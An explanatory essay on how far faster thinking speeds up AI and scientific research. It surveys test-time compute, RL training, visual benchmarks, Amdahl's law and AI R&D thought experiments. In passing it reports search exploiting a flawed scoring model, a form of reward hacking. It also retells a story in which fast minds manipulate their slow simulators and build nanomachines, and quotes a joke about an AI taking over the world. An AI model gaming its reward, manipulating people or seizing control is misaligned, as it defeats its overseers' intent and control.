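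The experiment shows whether computation is better used on a larger model or on more thinking time. It doesn't show that the small model had the large one's abilities, because the large model got no extra time to think. The researchers also chose the best method for each level of difficulty, and didn't count the computation used to find out how hard each problem was. With the method chosen this way, 16 attempts could do nearly as well as 64 without it.

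More searching sometimes made the small model worse. On easy problems, a method that kept only the best-scoring partial solutions became less accurate as it was given more computation. It had started to find wrong solutions that the scoring model rated highly, such as ones that ended in repetitive, empty steps or stopped after one or two lines. A faster search finds such scoring errors sooner. The method that simulated the most steps ahead did worst overall for the computation it used. An earlier scoring model, trained on human judgements of another model's work, was so easy to exploit that the researchers gave up on it.

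### What training had to supply

The small model needed further training before it could use the extra time. Asking a model of that period to correct its own mistakes did very little, so Snell and colleagues trained theirs on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, which taught it to find an error and fix it. Its answers then kept improving beyond the four revisions it had practised. But a simple version of the method turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers had to use voting or a scoring model to pick the best answer in the sequence.

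The models also needed to have learned the relevant facts in training. The researchers chose competition mathematics because they expected extra thinking to help most when a model has already learned the basic facts and the hard part is drawing conclusions from them. If a model's training data never mentioned a country, the model can't work out the name of that country's capital by thinking longer.

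Developers have since found a way to teach models to use long chains of reasoning well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems with known answers, a program scores each final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and training makes the attempts that scored 1 more likely. The "reasoning models" trained this way do much better at mathematics and programming. Yue and colleagues asked whether the training had given them new abilities or only made them more consistent at things they could already do.

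Yue and colleagues used mathematics problems, programming problems and questions about images to compare models before and after this training. The models before training, called base models, had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and included Llama 3.1 8B. A problem counted as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right, a measure called pass@$k$. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

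Here is an invented example of how that can happen, with two problems.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on A. It has also stopped trying the approach that occasionally worked on B.

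Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems in a set of school-level mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, with correct reasoning for 23. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the chains of reasoning that the trained models produced.

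If Yue and colleagues are right, this kind of training works a lot like a speed-up. When a perfect verifier is available, raising the chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is worth as much as making

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-p_1)}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

attempts instead of one. Going from 1 to 50 per cent, for example, is worth 69 attempts, so a chip 69 times faster would do as well. Without a verifier, the comparison breaks down, because the trained model's single answer is right half the time and the untrained model's 69 answers are an unsorted heap.

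Distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. From those solutions, the small model learned ways of reasoning it hadn't shown before, and it could then solve problems that the base model didn't solve even with many attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model. A curriculum is a sequence of training problems, typically from easier to harder. It might help because a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost never be rewarded for it, so training has nothing to reinforce. Training on easier problems first can raise the model's chance on the hard one to, say, one in a hundred, so it starts to get rewards.

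AlphaGo Zero had a curriculum of this kind built in. Because it played against itself, it won about half its games at every stage and always had successes to learn from. It is also a clear case of reinforcement learning taking a program far beyond its starting abilities. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models after modest amounts of training. One of the programming models had trained on 12,000 problems in 832 steps. They think that longer training, or training in which a model acts and sees the results over many turns, might produce new abilities. Their finding is good evidence about the training methods of early 2025 but weaker evidence about current ones.

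### When more thinking is no help

Extra thinking can also fail in a model that has learned to reason at length. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025) compares reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, given the same amount of computation, on puzzles of adjustable complexity. The ordinary models did better on the simplest puzzles and the reasoning models did better on those of medium complexity, but both failed completely beyond a certain complexity. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

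More speed wouldn't have helped with that last failure, since the models stopped before using all the time they had. They were also poor at following an explicit algorithm, which the theorem about written steps shows some transformer can do. But these were the limits of models in mid-2025. Since then, AI has helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanity's First Exam*. Proofs at that level need long chains of correct reasoning, and a proof checker is a verifier that rejects invalid steps, however persuasive they seem.

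Current models can have the opposite problem. In a hobbyist's experiment called *Make No Mistakes*, Claude and GPT models received one-line requests to build small programs, such as a to-do list, at different settings for reasoning effort. At the maximum setting, three Claude models used their entire allowance of 128,000 tokens on thinking and never started the program, on all six tasks. The experiment ran each combination of model, task and setting only once, without the surrounding software that developers normally use, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Still, it illustrates a limit that a faster chip doesn't remove. The allowance was in tokens, not seconds, so the Taalas chip would only have used it up sooner.

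### Easy questions about pictures

Kelly and colleagues, who are mostly at Google DeepMind, designed their exam to find out how often models fail at things that people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants each. Of these questions, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

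Under this scoring, extra attempts make passing harder. A model that is right with probability $p$ gets at least one success in $k$ independent tries with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, but gets all $k$ right with probability only $p^k$. To pass a family on the strict measure, a model has to answer all four variants correctly in each of four runs, or 16 out of 16. The five best of the 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, and passed an average of 85.8 per cent of families. If a model that is right 97 per cent of the time made its errors independently, it would pass only $0.97^{16}$, or 61 per cent. So the errors are concentrated in a few families, and the models are almost perfectly reliable on the rest.

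Repeated attempts at the exam can also hide the difference between a weak model and a strong one. The researchers chart 12 models from three companies, including some of the smaller, faster ones. On a lenient measure that allows four tries, all 12 scored between 98.5 and 100 per cent, but on the strict measure they ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent. With a verifier to pick out the successes, the weakest model would look almost as good as the best, but someone who has to rely on the first answer would notice a very large difference.

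Mistakes in seeing the image accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, although only 58 per cent of the questions had images. Rojas lists the commonest errors as misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31 per cent, and miscounting objects, at 23 per cent. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. (The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once, so error rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower.)

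One likely reason is that the model can only reason about what it has taken in. A transformer turns an image into a set of numbers before it starts to write, and if those numbers don't record whether the fourth mug is steaming, the model can't recover it by reasoning. With text, the model can go back to the exact words at every step. With images, it would be like the sped-up dog in a slow house, with plenty of time to think about too little information. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a model might also take in the image accurately and then lose count.

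Models fail more often on harder visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models at their highest effort settings on 17 kinds of task, with five questions of each kind. Most people would solve these by looking back and forth, for example to count the separate regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85 questions right and scored zero on 11 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5, which does very well at reasoning and programming, got 3.5 per cent. These models were current in July 2026 and already have successors, but their results show that a system can be much better at reasoning than at seeing. The models also tended to get different questions right, so models of this kind can answer some of the questions that each one missed.

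Looking at an image again ought to help more than thinking about it again, and some tests let models take another look. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools for inspecting the images and running code on them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 59 per cent, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. Models often got a question wrong even after a long inspection. The comparison can't show what Claude would have scored with fewer tool calls, because it is between two different models. Claude may need the extra calls to match a model that sees more on its first look.

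## Fast researchers and slow experiments

A human scientist can already reach human insights, so the limit that stops the dog doesn't apply to a sped-up scientist. But bacteria still grow, patients recover and telescopes collect light at their usual pace, so the scientist soon runs out of new facts to think about. Speed therefore helps a capable mind more when thinking makes up a larger share of its work.

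### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used this point against the idea of a technological singularity, a burst of progress that some people expect to follow the first smarter-than-human machine. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he imagined such a machine appearing on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped to live long enough to benefit. Kelly wrote that "not much" would happen the next day.

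Thinkism is Kelly's name for the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem will solve it. His main examples are cancer and ageing. A machine could not work out how a cell ages by reading every published paper on cells, because the papers don't contain the data. Researchers have to collect it from living cells, which takes days, months or years because a cell's metabolism is slow. A drug trial that counts how many patients are alive after five years takes five years, even if the researchers analyse the results in a second.

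Kelly also wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would know nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That goes too far, since a better physicist might find something new in data already collected. But he was answering a specific forecast, in which a machine works out how to design proteins within hours, emails orders to laboratories and has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology two days later. He accepted that such a machine would speed up science, but disagreed about how much.

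An obvious reply is that a fast mind could experiment on simulated cells. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), in which Kelly repeats his argument, answers that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, so people have to check at the real thing's pace whether the omission matters. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because the rules of Go describe the game completely. Kelly's answer is a fair point about new models, but a good model doesn't need to be checked every time someone uses it. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's first post, notes that engineers now design large bridges by routine calculation from known physics.

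### Learning physics from a flickering sky

Earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a story about how much a fast and able civilisation could learn from very little evidence. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star a second, each becoming 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes stop after a month and a half, when there have been 4,194,304 of them.

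People treat the changes as a string of ones and zeros. The string falls into groups of 32 and roughly repeats itself after 512 groups, so it seems to be a picture with 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of work, two theories remain: that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or that it shows a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Ten years later a second picture begins to arrive, and its first 128 signals are enough to favour the five-dimensional space. The third picture, after another ten years, shows how the objects accelerate. The fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

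The senders turn out to be rather stupid beings who are running our universe on a computer. Three of their days last half a billion years for us, so humans think about 60 billion times as fast as they do. In those three days, humans learn the aliens' psychology, get access to their internet, solve their version of protein folding and trick someone into mixing the vials that produce the first tiny machines.

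Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein wasted nearly all of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, as a serious hypothesis though perhaps not the leading one. Two frames give the apple's speed, and a third shows the speed changing. In principle, a few frames could contain enough information for this. A yes-or-no signal can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 40 signals could pick out one hypothesis from a trillion equally likely ones. The first picture had over four million signals, although its repetitions reduce the useful number.

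But Yudkowsky concedes that a signal carries no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with. For an apple falling one metre, general relativity and Newton's theory predict positions that differ by far less than a pixel, so the webcam could not show which theory was right. Astronomers could tell the two apart by studying Mercury's orbit, but they needed telescopes and decades of records. A fast mind might think of every plausible theory of ageing in an afternoon and still need Kelly's slow cells to find out which is right.

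The story also changes more than speed, since its humans are cleverer than real ones and start with all of human mathematics. *Think Twice* gives a real example of how much prior knowledge helps. In one study, half the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon made of only 42 grey pixels (six by seven), or about 168 ones and zeros, because they already knew what he looked like. Someone who had never seen a picture of him could not have recognised him, however long they had to think.

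*Think Twice* is more persuasive about inventions that came late. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight was in 1783. A Greek device from about 100 BC used some 30 bronze gears to show the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, and nobody is known to have built anything as intricate for more than 1,400 years. These delays weren't due to a lack of data, so they may have been due to a lack of ideas that faster thinkers could have had sooner. But a lack of money, interest or skilled craftsmen could also explain them.

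### What waiting does to a project

Suppose a research project takes ten years, seven spent thinking and three spent waiting for experiments. If the researchers think ten times faster, the seven years shrink to 0.7 but the three years stay the same, so the project takes 3.7 years, a speedup of 2.7 times. Even if thinking took no time, the project would still take three years, a speedup of 3.3 times.

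The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If a share $w$ of the original time is waiting, and thinking becomes $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{w + \dfrac{1-w}{k}}.$$

As $k$ grows, $S$ approaches $1/w$ and never passes it.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
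|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

In most of these rows, going from a thousandfold speed-up to Vinge's millionfold gains almost nothing. A project that is 10 per cent waiting gains less from a thousandfold speed-up than a project with no waiting gains from a tenfold one.

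The law describes how soon one project finishes. A fast researcher could start other projects during the three years of waiting. With enough equipment, someone who thinks ten times faster could complete ten times as many projects in a career, though each would still take 3.7 years. So waiting limits how good an answer the researcher can reach by a deadline much more than it limits how many answers they reach per year.

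### Where thinking is the slow part

In the third section of his 2013 paper, on the returns on speed, Yudkowsky writes that time as an economic resource provides serial depth. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone discovered electricity. Hiring more people does little to speed up a series of discoveries that build on one another. He points out that Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, which suggests that its best future discoveries depend on its present ones. (The researcher Carl Shulman told him that Intel may also be waiting to build on discoveries made elsewhere.) A faster mind gets through the thinking at each step sooner.

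Computers can carry out extremely long chains of steps. If humans had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the total number of remarks would be about a hundredth of the number of steps a 2013 processor performs in a day. Each of the processor's steps is far simpler than a remark, though.

How much a field gains from faster thinkers depends on how far thinking speed limits its progress. Yudkowsky puts mathematics at one extreme, where progress depends only on how fast people think. At the other he puts particle physics, which is limited by access to accelerators, and much of astronomy. He suggests that astronomers who thought twice as fast would only be more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. He tests whether instruments limit a field by looking at whether they sit idle at night. Nobody would shut down a particle accelerator every night, but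 most laboratories close so that the researchers can sleep, which they would not do if the instruments were the slow part.

The test only applies to laboratories whose researchers think at normal speed. An instrument that people use for eight hours a day can do three times as much work if it runs around the clock. Researchers who thought ten times faster would soon reach that limit, and then they would have to wait for time on the instrument, as the astronomers do.

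At seventeen, Yudkowsky used to ask what would happen once computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months were doing the research, but by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed. He informally ranked better-designed minds first, larger or faster minds second, and a greater number of minds last. He held that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences, and noted that humans did not become the planet's dominant species by evolving the fastest neurons.

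On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No stage of the work had to wait for a physical experiment or observation.

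This fits Yudkowsky's picture of mathematics, but speed alone didn't prove the hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude also had its training and a proof checker, which is a perfect verifier. Speed helped determine when the proof arrived, but a much weaker model on faster chips might never have found it.

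### Paying to shorten the wait

If waiting is the main thing slowing research, people will spend money to reduce it. Halving the waiting in the ten-year project saves a year and a half. That is 15 per cent of the total time with ordinary researchers, but 41 per cent of the 3.7 years the project takes with researchers who think ten times faster, so faster experiments become much more valuable. Yudkowsky makes this argument against people who think slow equipment would make fast minds useless. He says nobody has had a strong reason to build much faster tools while human brains set the pace.

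He also sees a weakness in this reply, since building an instrument takes far longer than rewriting a program. A fast mind could wait ages, by its own sense of time, for better tools, even if the wait looked short from outside. In a joke in a footnote, an AI that took over the world in four days complains that it had to wait 20,000 years of its own time for its proteins to arrive, which implies a speed-up of nearly two million. He prefers to imagine a whole fast civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than one spirit trapped in a statue, because the civilisation would be looking for every way to get faster tools.

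*Think Twice* lists ways to get more out of experiments. Researchers can run them faster, make them smaller, run many at once and choose them better. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Running experiments at once doesn't shorten any single wait, because a five-year trial with a million patients still takes five years. But it can shorten a chain of waits. Suppose ten experiments have to follow one another, each takes three years, and each has two possible results that determine which experiment comes next. Done in order, they take 30 years. A laboratory that ran every possible follow-up at the start would need

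$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 1{,}023$$

experiments, and it would have its answer in three years. A chain of twenty would need over a million. Someone also has to work out in advance what every follow-up would be, which is a job for fast thinkers. The trick fails when a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as the next generation of mice.

Yudkowsky suggested that if a machine could predict the shapes of proteins by thought alone, advanced nanotechnology might follow very soon. In 2020, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins, after learning from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. The nanotechnology hasn't followed. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and he had a far more general mind in view. But AlphaFold's reliance on those measurements shows that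 a problem that seems to require only thought can still depend on many earlier experiments.

The wider economy depends even less on how fast researchers think. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about half of productivity growth to workers having more machines, buildings and other capital. Private research accounts for only about a tenth, and much of it may need laboratories and equipment as well as researchers.

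### A company with slow staff and a company with fast staff

Research on AI itself is an intermediate case. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but computing power is scarce. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) compared three imaginary AI companies to explore what would happen if staff became slower or faster while total computing power stayed the same. The H100 in the table is a type of Nvidia chip.

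| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All average for a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading company | All as good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

Each company gets about 10 million chip-years in total. AutomatedCorp represents a company staffed by 200,000 copies of an AI that works 50 times faster than a person, so its 50 years pass in one calendar year.

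Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that if cutting the staff's time, numbers and quality slows progress that much, increasing all three should speed it up by a similar amount. They expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. They would ask anyone who thinks progress depends mainly on computing power why SlowCorp seems so badly handicapped when it has just as much computing power as NormalCorp.

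They support the symmetry with another thought experiment, about aliens who think 50 times slower than humans and have only average researchers. To these aliens, the step up to NormalCorp would look the way the step up to AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they might also suspect that it wouldn't help much. Unless we have a particular reason to think the benefit of faster staff runs out at the human level, we should expect our step to help about as much as theirs.

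The guess of a twentyfold gain is bold. By Amdahl's law, if the staff were 50 times faster and nothing else changed, a gain that large would mean that they had originally spent only 3 per cent of their working time waiting. But AutomatedCorp also has more and better staff, so the thought experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from speed.

Greenblatt and Lifland list several reasons why the two steps might not match. A week may be too short to get anything started. Having a few brilliant researchers may matter more than making everyone brilliant. Extra staff also get in each other's way, which is why Greenblatt and Lifland cut SlowCorp's staff only 5-fold but increased AutomatedCorp's 50-fold. Finally, a company may already have balanced its spending on staff and chips, as a farmer balances land and water. Losing most of the water would ruin the farmer's crop, but having a hundred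 times as much would hardly improve it. They doubt that this last reason matters much, because the computing power used in AI research had grown more than ten-millionfold in the previous 12 years without researchers running out of uses for it.

Readers raised further objections. One pointed out that a SlowCorp researcher with 625,000 chips would have no idea what to do with them, since AI companies have adapted their methods to far fewer chips per person. Large training runs take longer than a week, so SlowCorp couldn't finish one. A company that had always had slow staff and abundant chips would have automated much more and would do far better, though nobody knows how much better. This is a serious problem because the argument relies on SlowCorp being obviously hopeless, and it is hopeless partly because it has been placed in a world whose methods were developed for different conditions.

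Another reader argued that companies are mainly short of experiments close to the size of the largest models. A company might run many tests on tiny models and never discover how to train a model to reason, because tiny models can't learn to reason. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, trained with perhaps a thousand times less computation, and run many experiments near that size. He estimated that this would lose a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which AutomatedCorp might soon make up.

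A third reader warned that a thousand research groups working in parallel might have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold gain was more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt replied that even on a harsh assumption, having 50 times as many workers would help about as much as making the original workers 5 times faster. The workers in his example are also 50 times faster, and extra speed doesn't lead to duplicated work in the same way.

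### Choosing better experiments

At AutomatedCorp, each researcher has only one chip, so choosing experiments well matters more than thinking of them quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI models and called it experimental research taste. A researcher who matches an expert's score with half the experimental computation has twice the expert's taste.

The test has eight open-ended AI research problems. A model designs an experiment, a separate coding program carries it out and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. The coding program is the same for every model, so coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, with at least two on each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the standard.

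The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The gain came from making better choices. Running a model faster would finish the same experiments sooner, but it wouldn't reduce the number the model needed.

In the ten-year project, this kind of gain shortens the part that fast thinking can't. If researchers need 2.3 times less experimenting, the three years of waiting fall to 1.3. Combined with tenfold faster thinking, the project takes 2.0 years and goes 5 times faster, compared with 2.7 times from faster thinking alone. The limit for infinitely fast thinkers rises from 3.3 to 7.7. (This assumes that better choices save as much time in the laboratory as they save in computation, which nobody has shown for cells or patients.)

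The figure of 2.3 is quite uncertain because it comes from only eight problems. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which would make the imaginary project between 3.0 and 7.2 times faster. The trend is also unclear. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when they looked at the models' final scores, they found a steady doubling about every 14.6 months, with no sudden acceleration.

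TasteVal also gives the model its problem, and choosing a problem may be harder. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement among humans was 77 per cent and chance would give 50. A fast researcher with poor judgement about questions would use up laboratory time on well-designed experiments of little value.

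### What faster decisions gain and lose

Some work is useful only if it is done quickly. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg gives the example of a car's airbag, whose control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds after a crash begins to decide whether to fire. A better decision made a second later would be too late to protect anyone. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them, but only because detection, transmission and reaction are all quick enough. In cases like these, extra speed does little until it crosses a threshold and makes something new possible.

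Speed also improves control. A slow helmsman turns the wheel, sees no effect, turns it further and then finds the boat has swung too far. A faster one corrects small errors before they grow. If the boat speeds up by the same factor, as in a uniform speed-up, the advantage disappears.

Sandberg uses Bostrom's theory that the value of a discovery is the value of having the answer earlier than we otherwise would, since somebody would probably have found most discoveries eventually. So if two problems are equally important but faster computing can bring forward the answer to only one of them, that one should get the extra effort. In Yudkowsky's reply about money, speed makes the slow part of a project more valuable to improve. But by Sandberg's argument, speed also gives researchers a reason to avoid the slow part by choosing projects without one, such as mathematics.

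Starting immediately isn't always the fastest way to finish, either. Suppose a calculation would take ten years on today's computers, and computers double in speed every two years. Someone who waits 3.6 years and then buys a new machine will need only another 2.9 years, finishing after about 6.5 years in total.

A fast decision can also be worse because it is based on less information. Sandberg's simplest example is a light sensor. If about 100 particles of light arrive per reading, random variation is about 10 per cent. A sensor that takes readings 100 times as often receives about one particle per reading, and the variation is as large as the signal. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a message about the 1973 Yom Kippur war and trading programs treated it as current news. Checking the message would have taken too long for a trader who needed to be first.

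People supervising a fast system have an even harder job. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is barely enough time for a phone call, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi. Stock exchanges have automatic rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. These rules work as fast as the traders do, but they catch only the kinds of trouble that somebody described in advance. Sandberg suggests that slowing down helps with problems people solve mainly by learning from experience, because it gives them more time to gain that experience.
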